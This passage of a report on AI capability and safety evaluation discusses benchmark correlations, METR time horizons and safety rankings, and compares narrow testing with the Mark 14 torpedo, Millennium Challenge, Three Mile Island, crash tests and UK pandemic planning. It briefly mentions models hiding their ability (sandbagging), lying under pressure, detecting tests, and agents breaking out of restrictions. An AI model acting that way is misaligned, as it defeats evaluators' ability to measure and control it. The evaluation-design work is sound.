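The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line, that the unexplained spread is the same at every level of ability, and that the index alone determines which models are in the group. On real benchmarks, the first two assumptions fail when the best models approach a perfect score. The third fails if a model is in the group because its developer trained it heavily for that domain.

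The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's figures, keeping the assumption that leading models have 30% of the full spread. The last two columns show how often the model with the higher predictor score would also have the higher domain score if scores are normally distributed.

| Case | Correlation, all models | Unexplained spread | Correlation, leading models | Pairs in the right order, all models | Pairs in the right order, leading models |
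|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index and a typical benchmark | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 86% | 68% |
| One benchmark and another | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 76% | 60% |
| Index and the benchmark that fits it worst | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 65% | 55% |

With their fuller method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos ranked 83.8% of model pairs in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure rose to 92.1% for models at least five points apart, but leading models are often closer than that.

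Range restriction makes it harder to rank the leading models, but it doesn't make the prediction for any one of them less accurate, because the unexplained spread is still 0.44. It is therefore easier to predict whether a model will score above 70 than which of two rivals will score higher. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks will correlate strongly in a published data set that runs from 2019 to 2026, even if they would rank today's models differently.

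*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) gives an example from early 2026. Across 34 models, scores on a software test (SWE-bench Verified) and a science test (GPQA Diamond) had a correlation of 0.72. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on the software test. By the overall trend, they should have been within about 0.7 points on science (0.513 × 1.3), but they were 9.1 points apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the science score that its coding score predicted, while Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company and generation, was about 3 points above. A buyer who had tested only coding would have seen almost no difference between the five models. Most of the scores came from the developers themselves, and newer models have since replaced these. The paper also proposes a speculative theory borrowed from physics, but the comparison of scores doesn't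 depend on it.

### The same trend at very different levels

A correlation between two abilities doesn't show how well a model performs in absolute terms. The two can be perfectly correlated across models even if every model is much worse at one than at the other.

METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this measure to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, competition maths and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website. Horizons in all these areas were growing at similar rates, with computer use about two years behind. Self-driving improved more slowly.

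METR models the chance of success as σ(β · log₂(h/t)), where σ is the logistic curve, h is the AI system's horizon, t is the time the task takes a person and β is about 0.6 on METR's own tasks. A system with a 100-minute horizon for software and a 2-minute horizon for computer use would have a σ(0.6 × 3.3) ≈ 88% chance of success on a ten-minute software task, but a σ(0.6 × −2.3) ≈ 20% chance on a ten-minute computer task. Applying its software results directly to computer use would therefore greatly overstate its success rate, even though progress in the two areas is correlated.

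The absolute times are well out of date, because these models came from the first half of 2025 and horizons have since grown several-fold. The estimate for computer use was also noisy, and inaccurate mouse clicks caused many of the failures in one of its benchmarks. But in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A note on the method's limitations by one of its main authors at METR (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even for software, the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty.

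This is a serious problem for capability thresholds, because a threshold is an absolute level. To predict whether a model has reached a threshold in one domain, an evaluator needs at least some results from that domain to show how far the model's performance there is above or below its performance in other domains.

### Safety scores behave differently

Developers want every capability score to go up. They have more choice about safety behaviour, because they can train a highly capable model to refuse nearly every risky request or hardly any.

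In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability and found that many were strongly correlated with it. For example, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions partly measures how much the model knows. A developer could therefore present a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. If a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with the capability measure, testers learn little from it that they couldn't have predicted from the model's capability score.

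The frontier-risk results in *DeepSight* look very different. The toolkit's nine "dimensions" are existing benchmarks that each give a safety rate, and the overall score is the simple average of those rates. Several measure honesty or behaviour during testing, including whether a model hides its ability (sandbagging) or lies under pressure (the MASK benchmark). Another, WMDP, covers knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The table shows where four of the 14 models ranked, with 1 as the safest.

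| Model | Overall | Sandbagging | Manipulation | MASK | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 | 9 | 13 (joint last) | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 3 | 10 (joint) | 1 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 1 | 12 | 8 | 14 |

*DeepSight* reports that no model came first on more than two dimensions. That is true only if ties are excluded, because GPT-4o won two outright and tied for first on two more. The average correlation between the nine rankings is a better summary. Calculated from the published scores, it is less than 0.05. The equivalent figure for Zhu's twelve capability benchmarks was 0.79.

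Some of that difference comes from weak measurement. On two of the nine benchmarks the average safety rate was about 95% or higher, so chance differences on a few cases decide the ranking. On another, five models tied at the top with 96.88%, apparently 31 of 32 cases. Random error lowers any correlation. If half the variance in each of two tests is noise, their correlation can't exceed 0.5, even if they measure exactly the same thing. The 14 models are also closer in age than those in most capability studies, so range restriction applies here too. The true correlations are probably higher than 0.05, but there is no sign of a strong general factor for safety.

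Manipulation scores show most clearly why extrapolating is risky. Models released in 2024 and early 2025 mostly had safety rates of around 30%. Several from later in 2025 scored only 1% to 5%, although they were generally more capable, and then GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 23% and 28%. A forecast based on capability would have missed both the fall and the recovery. However, *DeepSight* is unclear about what the score means, describing it both as resistance to manipulation and as how hard it is to get the model to manipulate others.

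*DeepSight* found that models with stronger cognitive abilities tended to have better defences against ordinary harmful content. So an evaluator who can run only a few safety tests may do best to drop one whose scores closely follow capability and keep one whose scores don't, once repeated runs have shown that the second test's results are stable.

### When a prediction is good enough

Suppose a model's general ability predicts a score of 60 on a test of some risky skill, a score of 70 would call for extra safeguards, and predictions have the typical error of 6.5 points worked out above. The threshold is then about 1.5 typical errors above the predicted score, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the model has crossed it is roughly 6%. With a predicted score of 45, the chance would be negligible. Both chances are higher if large misses are more common than in a normal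 distribution, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos found for benchmark scores.

A 6% risk of missing a crossed threshold may be acceptable for tax advice but not for help with a pathogen. The overall risk also grows with the number of tests skipped. If an evaluator skips ten tests and each carries an independent 6% risk, the chance of missing at least one crossed threshold is about 46%.

Skipping a test makes most sense when evaluators have already run it on many similar models, its results closely followed the general factor, the predicted score is far from any level that would change a decision, and a mistake would be easy to reverse. Choosing between versions of a model during training often meets these conditions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest their method for this kind of use, but warn that a predictable score doesn't make a benchmark unnecessary, because running it can still show where a model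 fails or whether its training data included the questions.

Evaluators should be much more reluctant to skip a test if the model is unusual. Epoch AI says that a highly specialised model may score low on its index even if it is very capable in its own field. For example, a modest model trained on biological data could look harmless on an index made up mostly of maths and coding. Evaluators should also be more reluctant to skip a test for a new kind of task, even within a familiar subject. Models that beat experts on written biology tests gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory trial, so written scores did not reliably predict practical help even within biology.

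Predictions are also useful when testers do run the test. If a model that codes very well does far worse at hacking than its other scores suggest, the testers may have set up the test badly, or the model may be hiding its ability. A score far above the prediction might mean that the model saw the answers in training. In either case, the testers can see which result to investigate further.

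## What happened when armed forces tested and planned for one kind of threat?

Armed forces can seldom try a weapon or a plan in a real war, so they judge it from tests that only partly resemble one. In three American cases, the testing or planning went wrong in different ways. The Navy tested a torpedo under too few conditions, defence planners built their forces around too few wars, and the controllers of a large war game barred the opposing side from moves that upset the schedule.

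### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the newest torpedo on American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. It had to run at the depth the crew had set and then explode, either on hitting a ship or when a magnetic device detected the hull above it. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance favoured the magnetic method because the underside of a ship has no armour.

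The Bureau relied on its torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, to test the weapon and certify it for combat, according to the Naval Submarine League. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history, says each torpedo went to the fleet with a log of its own trial runs. But the trials differed from combat in ways that hid three separate faults.

The first fault was that the torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep. Its depth control sensed water pressure, but designers had moved it to a part of the torpedo where it didn't respond properly. The depth recorder used in trials also relied on pressure and was also badly placed, so its error matched the control's and the logs looked fine.

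Newport occasionally checked the depth independently by firing torpedoes through nets and measuring how far down the holes were, but the work was slow and expensive, and currents pushed the nets out of shape. When the nets and the recorders disagreed, the staff believed the recorders.

Saving money made the trials less realistic in another way. Torpedoes were expensive (the Mark 15, a similar weapon for surface ships, cost $10,000), so crews fitted a practice head that made the torpedo float at the end of its run. The Bureau then gradually increased the explosive in the real warhead from 507 pounds to 668, and the practice heads no longer matched it. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass beneath the target ship to avoid damaging either, and nobody measured how far beneath it they went.

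There was at least one clear warning. In 1938, destroyer crews off California found that half their torpedoes did not work properly. Many came up with mud on their noses in water 90 feet deep. The Bureau sent an officer to investigate, but he gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling.

The second fault was in the magnetic exploder, which sometimes went off too early. In May 1926 the Navy used the device to sink an old submarine with the first shot, then ran no more destructive tests of it before the war. An exploder that worked only half the time would have had an even chance of passing that test. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in a device that fails 10% of the time, testers need 29 shots (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). At the Mark 15's price, 29 torpedoes would have cost $290,000, and the Navy would also have needed target ships.

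A much cheaper test was available, because the fleet was already firing practice torpedoes under ships. Those shots could have shown how the magnetic device behaved in many places and with many crews. But the Bureau kept the device secret even from the fleet and issued a dummy version until the summer of 1941. Newport did most of its testing at one magnetic latitude, although the earth's magnetic field varies from place to place. A physicist who visited in 1939 found four causes of early explosions and told the Bureau that Newport's engineers weren't testing the device properly.

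The third fault was in the contact exploder, which often failed when a torpedo hit a ship squarely. The impact created so much friction that the firing pin moved too slowly or too weakly. Newport had noticed this in the late 1930s, tested the exploder and fitted a stronger spring. Later torpedoes ran faster and hit harder, so that spring was no longer enough, and nobody repeated the test.

In combat, each fault hid the next. While torpedoes ran far too deep, few got close enough to a hull to reveal the faults in the exploders. In the summer of 1942 the fleet fired torpedoes through nets, and on 1 August the Navy officially announced that they ran 10 feet too deep. Once the depth was corrected, crews began to report early explosions. Submariners thought that about 10% of their shots exploded early, while the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2%. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific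 Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to disconnect the magnetic device. *Torpedoes* dates the order to 24 July 1943, and NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, dates it to June.

Crews now depended on the contact exploder, and its failures became obvious. On 24 July the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes exploded. The captain brought one torpedo home for inspection, and it was in good condition.

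Narrow testing then succeeded. Submariners at Pearl Harbor fired torpedoes into a cliff and dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates, while the Bureau fired at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay. Both groups found that a direct hit jammed the firing pin. The submariners made the pin lighter, the Bureau added a stronger spring, and NavWeaps reports that the fault was gone by September. These tests focused on a single question about a single part, and they led within weeks to a fix for a problem that years of routine trials had missed. But the testers already had a very good idea of where to look from the *Tinosa*'s experience.

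The Mark 14 was therefore tested under too few conditions. Newport checked the right things, depth and detonation, but with the wrong weight, the wrong instrument and too little variety. The head of the Bureau later ordered it not to adopt any torpedo device that had not been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle.

### Planning for named wars

Military planners also use imagined wars to test decisions about what forces to build. The Pentagon's Bottom-Up Review of 1993, its first full reassessment after the Cold War, planned mainly for two regional wars at nearly the same time. Its main examples were an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean attack on South Korea. The review also considered smaller operations such as peacekeeping, but the two wars largely determined the size of the forces.

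Planning that starts from particular enemies is called threat-based planning. It gives planners specific things to estimate, such as how many tanks an enemy has and how long reinforcements would take to arrive. But they risk building a force that suits the imagined war very well and does badly if the details change.

The alternative is capabilities-based planning, which aims to provide capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges and circumstances, within a budget that forces planners to choose. Davis (2002), working at RAND, a research organisation, set out a version for the Pentagon in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), which adapted the approach for the US Navy, argues that the earlier method went wrong mainly by using single "point" scenarios, and less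 by considering specific threats. On this view, planners could reasonably name Iraq as a threat but should not have assumed one particular war with it.

In outline, the method works like this:

1. Planners list the missions that forces may have to carry out, such as stopping an invading army, and the capabilities that each mission needs.
2. They vary the circumstances of each mission, including the warning time, access to nearby bases, and the enemy's strength and tactics. They run many combinations through fairly simple models to find out where a force would fail.
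3. They draw up different ways of providing each capability, including some that cost no more than existing plans.
4. They trace each success or failure from the whole campaign down to the mission and then to the component responsible, such as a shortage of transport aircraft.
5. They compare the options side by side as a portfolio, looking at cost as well as performance, and choose a mix that fits the budget.

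For example, suppose planners can afford one of three forces to stop an invasion, and their models give these results:

| Force, all at the same cost | Expected war | Little warning | No nearby bases | Strong air defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks shipped from home | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Fighters flying from nearby bases | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Long-range bombers | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

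The three forces seem equally good if the planners look only at the expected war. The other columns show that tanks are the least flexible choice, because fighters succeed wherever tanks do and also cope with a surprise attack.

But the table can't settle the choice between fighters and bombers, because each fails in one case. The planners have to decide whether losing the bases is more likely, or would matter more, than meeting strong air defences, which means thinking about actual enemies. This is the main objection to capabilities-based planning. Almost any weapon is useful in some scenario, so a long list of scenarios can justify whatever each service already wanted to buy. Davis's last step is supposed to prevent this by making planners choose within a budget, but it works only if they will say that some scenarios matter more than others.

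The Pentagon adopted the approach in its 2001 defence review, and Bennett, Davis and colleagues (2003) describe how the department planned to use it to transform its forces. The 2018 US National Defense Strategy returned to named rivals and made long-term competition with China and Russia the department's principal priorities. China in particular had become much stronger since 2001, and planners should pay more attention to a threat when it grows, so the change doesn't prove that the broader approach had failed.

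Planning around two wars meant using too few scenarios, but the practical harm is hard to measure. In 2001 the United States went to war in Afghanistan, a landlocked country that resembled neither of the two main scenarios. Forces built largely for other wars helped to bring down the Taliban government in about two months, so some of their capabilities carried over very well. They were much less successful in the long insurgency that followed.

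### Millennium Challenge 2002

One goal of the 2001 review was to get forces into distant regions despite an enemy's efforts to keep them out. The US military tested new ways of fighting such a war in Millennium Challenge 2002, a three-week war game that combined live troops with computer simulation. It involved about 13,500 service members and cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified documents.

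The Millennium Challenge war game covered 11 major concepts, 27 joint initiatives, 46 initiatives from the individual services and 22 war-fighting challenges, according to General Kernan, whose command ran it, at a Pentagon briefing afterwards (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Before the game, he had promised that the opposing force, called Red, would play freely and had "the ability to win".

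Red's commander was Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) describes how the American side, called Blue, sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. His forces fired missiles from the ground, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives attacked. The strike overwhelmed the Blue fleet's defences within about ten minutes and sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier. Blue had been counting on intercepting Red's communications, but Red avoided radio, using couriers for sensitive messages and flashing lights to direct aircraft on the ground.

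Accounts of the losses differ. OODA Loop, a security news site, describes an attack on a fleet of only 16 ships. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, reports that the controllers counted just four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. They reached that number by working backwards from the smallest number of ships that Blue needed to carry on.

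The controllers also limited what Red could do, and Van Riper's report dates many of their decisions. Before the start, they had let Blue's forces arrive unopposed and barred Red from major attacks at night. On 29 July they changed the rules so that Blue could start fighting at night but Red couldn't. The same day, the exercise director began sending orders to Red's units without going through Van Riper. The controllers had some of Red's air defences switch on their radars and take Blue's strikes, and planned to turn off any that survived. On 29 July and again on 1 August, they refused Red's requests to use chemical weapons. On 5 August, when Blue couldn't gather enough strength to take four islands, the controllers told Red to surrender two of them.

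Kernan defended these limits by distinguishing an exercise, which trains forces in existing methods, from an experiment, which tries out new ones. He wanted to study how commanders planned and shared information, so he had to get them as far as the landings. Live troops were waiting, and he had certain transport aircraft for only 36 hours. In a real war, commanders could wait for chemicals to disperse or land somewhere else, but the game lacked the time and training areas for either.

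He also argued that the sinking was partly a result of how the simulation was run. The real ships had to stay in approved training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match. That put the fleet much closer to Red's missiles than the Navy would normally sail. Controllers had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because those defences kept attacking civilian traffic.

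These are serious reasons to doubt the exact losses, but Van Riper's report describes a partial check. The simulation had wrongly stopped some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles fired by aircraft. When a retired naval officer removed every hit by aircraft-fired missiles, Blue's losses fell by only one ship. This doesn't correct for the fleet's position, but it suggests that the missile fault alone did not decide the battle.

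Refloating the fleet was a reasonable way to keep using the troops and equipment, but it was a mistake to treat what happened afterwards as evidence that the new methods worked. An Air Force commander said that stealth aircraft had major success in breaking through Red's air defences, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. But controllers had told Red to make some of those defences easy targets, so the result is weak evidence of how the aircraft would do against an enemy who hid them. According to the official final report, quoted by Zenko, controllers eventually limited Red so much that "the end state was scripted".

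Red's first strike, made during the short time when Red could still do what it wanted, was probably the most informative part of the game because it exposed a weakness. At the briefing, Major General Cash, who directed the experiments, said a new intelligence method had failed to warn Blue's staff of the attack, although their commander had sensed that one was coming. Kernan sent that method back for more work and put forward only two of the four main concepts as ready.

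Van Riper had his own agenda, since he was already a prominent critic of the ideas under test. But his report is more careful than his later reputation suggests. He rated the likely effect of each restriction separately and called several minor.

Millennium Challenge tested 84 concepts and initiatives, including the services' own, but it was narrow because the controllers barred Red from surprising moves. The long list may have given them more reason to restrict Red, since so much depended on one schedule that Red could disrupt. The Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003) later advised the command to concentrate on a very few specific problems and to reserve a small part of its resources for more speculative work.

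### How far the comparison with AI holds

Newport checked the torpedoes' depth control with an instrument that had the same error, much as OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train GPT-4o and to test it. Newport's test of the firing spring stopped being valid when torpedoes got faster, and an AI test can likewise go out of date when a developer gives a model new tools.

Red-teaming an AI model can go wrong the way Millennium Challenge did. Suppose outside testers find that a long emotional conversation makes a chatbot give dangerous advice, and the developer declares such conversations out of scope because the launch is a week away. The remaining tests may still be useful, but the developer can't honestly claim that the chatbot withstood attacks by testers who were free to choose their methods.

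However, a torpedo has one purpose, while a general AI model has many. Everyone at Newport agreed on what the Mark 14 should do, and engineers could have listed most of the conditions that mattered, such as speed, weight, angle of impact and magnetic latitude. "Test it as you would use it in battle" is clear advice for a torpedo, but much less clear for a model that one person uses to write software and another uses to talk about a divorce. No single setting represents all of the model's uses, and making one test more realistic won't reveal a harm in a use that nobody has thought of.

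At Newport, a live shot destroyed the torpedo, but AI testers can run the same model thousands of times at little cost and restore it after each run. Cost is therefore a weaker excuse for leaving out languages or longer conversations than it was for leaving out live warheads, though it still matters for trials with human participants. However, some AI models can detect that they are being tested, a problem Newport didn't face.

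Of the three cases, force planning is the most like designing an evaluation portfolio, because in both, planners divide a limited budget among dangers that may never happen. But ships and aircraft take years to build and stay in service for decades, while an AI developer can often add a new test in weeks. A developer with the wrong list of threats can therefore recover faster than a defence ministry, provided it revises the list.

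### Choosing cases because they failed

We can't work out from these cases how often narrow testing fails. The Mark 14 and Millennium Challenge are famous because something went wrong, and a torpedo that passed a few well-chosen tests and then worked would get little attention. To find out whether narrow testing causes failures, we would need to compare how often weapons failed after narrow testing and after broad testing, which means counting the successes in both groups.

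The Mark 15 came from the same Bureau in the same period as the Mark 14, and the Navy had never tried it in combat either, but *Torpedoes* calls it rugged and relatively reliable. Someone who studied only the Mark 15 might conclude that the Bureau's peacetime testing was good enough. Even the Mark 15's reliability is uncertain, because it also tended to run deep, and its faults had fewer chances to show. Ships fired it much less often than submarines fired the Mark 14, and almost 9,000 of the roughly 11,000 that the Navy bought during the war were still in storage at the end.

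## What happened when engineers and regulators tested for one kind of accident?

Civilian safety regulators often pick one demanding event, such as a burst pipe or a frontal crash, and require manufacturers to show that their designs would survive it. When something else goes wrong, inquiries and later tests often show in detail how the chosen event affected what people built. Most of these cases, like the Mark 14, are well known because they went badly, so they can show how narrow testing fails but not how often.

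### Three Mile Island

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so water has to keep flowing over it. In the most common type of American reactor, the water is at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If a pipe breaks, the water rushes out, and unless something replaces it, the fuel overheats and melts.

Before 1979, American nuclear safety analysis centred on the most violent form of this accident, where the largest pipe in the cooling system snaps and water pours out of both ends. Rules adopted by the Atomic Energy Commission in December 1973 required companies to show by calculation that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The rules covered a range of break sizes, but the largest break usually gave the worst result and so set the design limits.

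It was reasonable to start with a large break. Such a break could empty the reactor in less than a minute, so the emergency equipment had to work without human help. It also gave engineers a specific accident to design for, and it seemed obvious that a plant that could survive the biggest leak could survive a smaller one.

After a large break, the pressure in the reactor collapses and powerful low-pressure pumps can flood the core. But after a small leak, the pressure can stay too high for those pumps to push any water in. The plant then depends on smaller high-pressure pumps and on operators, who may have to keep track of what is happening for hours.

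The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, instead estimated how often each kind of accident would start and how often the safety systems would then fail. It put the chance of a pipe break wider than six inches at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, and of one between half an inch and two inches at about 1 in 1,000. If the safety systems were equally likely to fail in both cases, small breaks would cause ten times as many meltdowns. The study concluded that small leaks and operating disturbances, such as the loss of a pump, contributed more to the chance of a meltdown than large breaks did.

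Three years later, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis criticised the study for understating its uncertainties. But the group also complained that regulators and researchers were still paying too little attention to small leaks, disturbances and human error.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began at 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, according to *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (Kemeny, 1979). Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at one of the plant's two reactors. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam, and the reactor shut itself down within about ten seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving the signal to open, so it suggested that the valve had shut.

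Emergency pumps started automatically. The operators judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure. Water was escaping through the top of that tank, so the level rose even as the reactor lost water. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency supply. The leak lasted two hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a backup valve. Later examinations found that about half the core had melted. Although the water escaped through a valve rather than a broken pipe, the effect on the core was much like that of a small break.

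President Carter appointed a 12-member commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commissioners concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But they also blamed a preoccupation with large breaks and the belief that if a plant could control those, lesser accidents needed little analysis. The simulator used to train the operators could not reproduce the combination that confused them, a rising water level with falling pressure.

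A relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had cut back the emergency water too. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote memos asking for clearer instructions, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received the warning.

Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, pointed out in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that analysts had predicted this type of accident, and argued that the investigation gave no basis for calling reactors unsafe. He agreed that small breaks needed more emphasis. The Reactor Safety Study supports him on the first point, but that makes the failure more troubling, because the people who calculated risks knew about small leaks while the people who wrote the instructions and programmed the simulator were still preparing operators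 mainly for other accidents.

The years of work on large breaks still helped. The emergency pumps started automatically and could have kept the core covered. The containment building, designed to withstand a large break, held in most of the radioactive material, and the commission expected the physical effects on public health to be negligible. The equipment therefore worked fairly well in an accident that designers had not focused on, but the training and instruments were inadequate for it.

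After the accident, American plants improved their simulators and rewrote their emergency instructions. The old instructions required operators to identify the accident, but the new ones let them respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without knowing the cause. This prepares operators more broadly than adding small leaks to the list would, because it can also help in an accident that the list omits.

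### The untested side of the car

In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, crash-tests cars and publishes safety ratings. From 1995 its main frontal test drove a car at 40 miles per hour into a crushable barrier that covered 40% of the car's width on the driver's side. Manufacturers responded, and by 2012 nearly every new model earned the top rating. According to the IIHS, a driver in a car with the top rating is 46% less likely to die in a real frontal crash than one in a car with the lowest rating.

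People were still dying in frontal crashes in well-rated cars, so the institute studied those crashes. In research published in 2009, it found that nearly a quarter of the crashes that seriously injured or killed someone in the front seats involved only a small part of the car's front. When a car clips a tree or the corner of another vehicle, the impact can miss the main energy-absorbing beams and push the front wheel into the driver's footwell.

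In August 2012 the institute released results from a new test that reproduced this. A car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour with only 25% of its width, again on the driver's side. The institute first tested 11 luxury and near-luxury models, all of which had done well in the older test. Two earned the top rating of good, one was rated acceptable, four marginal and four poor. One of the two rated good was made by Volvo, which had been running similar tests on its own cars since the late 1980s. The idea of testing for a broader range of frontal crashes had therefore existed for about twenty years, but most manufacturers had little reason to spend money on it while it didn't improve their published ratings.

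Manufacturers then strengthened their cars for the new test. In 2016, to see how far the improvement extended, the IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned a good rating on the driver's side.

| Result on the passenger's side | Models |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
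| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

In the RAV4, the barrier pushed 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side. The RAV4 and the Rogue had visibly stronger structures on the driver's side. But some other models looked the same on both sides and still performed differently, so inspecting the structure could not replace a crash test.

Manufacturers had some reason to strengthen the driver's side first, because engineering time is limited and every moving car has a driver, while many have no passenger. But a buyer who saw a "good" rating would probably have assumed it covered the whole car, and more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

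The IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. The same problem then appeared in the back seat. In 2022 the institute added a dummy behind the driver to its older 40% overlap test, which cars had been passing easily for years. Of the first 15 small SUVs tested, two were rated good and nine were rated poor.

Each new test found a serious weakness in cars that had excellent scores, but the benefit of adding another test may shrink. The IIHS estimates that drivers of cars rated good in the 25% test are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. For the older test, the figure is 46%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because many of the cars in the 25% comparison had already been improved for the older test.

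### A pandemic plan built around influenza

The United Kingdom's pandemic planning is the closest parallel to an AI test programme organised around one catastrophe. Planners chose a severe scenario on expert advice and held exercises to see how the country would cope. In 2019 many people in the UK and abroad thought it was one of the best-prepared countries in the world. The public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in its first report that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Hallett, 2024, *Module 1 report*).

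The choice of influenza was reasonable. Three influenza pandemics had occurred in the twentieth century, so officials put the chance of another at 3% a year. Experts throughout the Western world considered pandemic influenza the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is.

The problem began with how officials represented other diseases. To keep the national risk assessment manageable, they grouped similar risks and described each group with a single "reasonable worst case scenario". They used only two such scenarios for infectious disease, and the 2019 versions differed greatly.

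| | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Casualties | 32.8 million (half the population) | 2,000 |
| Assumption about control | No allowance for countermeasures | Basic contact tracing stops the outbreak |

The first scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the second, and there was no scenario between them. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. It was a new disease, like the one in the second scenario, but it spread on the scale of the first.

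Officials had based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that caused outbreaks in many countries in 2002 and 2003 but only one confirmed infection in the UK. Their expert committee had called an outbreak of that size likely but warned that it couldn't estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. The health department still treated that size as the worst case, so the country didn't prepare for a larger outbreak of this kind.

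#### From a worst case to an expected outcome

The government's 2011 strategy, its only plan for a pandemic, assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. In a population of 67 million, that is 837,500 deaths. Its aim was to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks.

Planners therefore concentrated on hospital beds, staff absences and handling the dead. They assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so they gave little thought to mass testing, contact tracing or compulsory quarantine. Hallett objects that planners came to treat a scenario as inevitable when it was only meant to illustrate what might happen.

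Matt Hancock, who was health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the inquiry that this was a much bigger mistake than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. His argument is sound, although he had an obvious interest in criticising a plan that he had inherited and not changed. Adding a coronavirus to the list wouldn't have helped much if planners had assumed that it would also inevitably infect half the country. A plan for slowing influenza would probably have been more useful against Covid-19 than a longer list of diseases that planners didn't expect to slow.

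#### What the exercises missed

In February 2016, participants in Exercise Alice worked through an imagined outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. They asked for a plan to increase testing, a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, and a briefing on how South Korea had handled its 2015 MERS outbreak, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. Nobody took responsibility for the exercise's 12 actions, and neither the briefing on South Korea nor the planning for quarantine was completed.

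In October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. It began in the seventh week of the imagined pandemic, so participants never had to decide how to stop the virus early on. They still found that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic, even one caused by influenza. A new board was supposed to fix this, but it didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

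The UK had rehearsed for a small coronavirus outbreak and a large influenza outbreak. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or Public Health England combined the two scenarios and asked how to slow a new disease that might cause a pandemic. No exercise in any of the four nations tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

The country ignored much of what it learned from a coronavirus exercise and also neglected repairs to its influenza plan, which weakens the claim that focus alone was to blame. A broader programme that was equally bad at acting on its results would have failed too. Similarly, OpenAI staff had seen agents breaking out of their restrictions weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the warning didn't reach the right people.

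#### What carried over to the coronavirus

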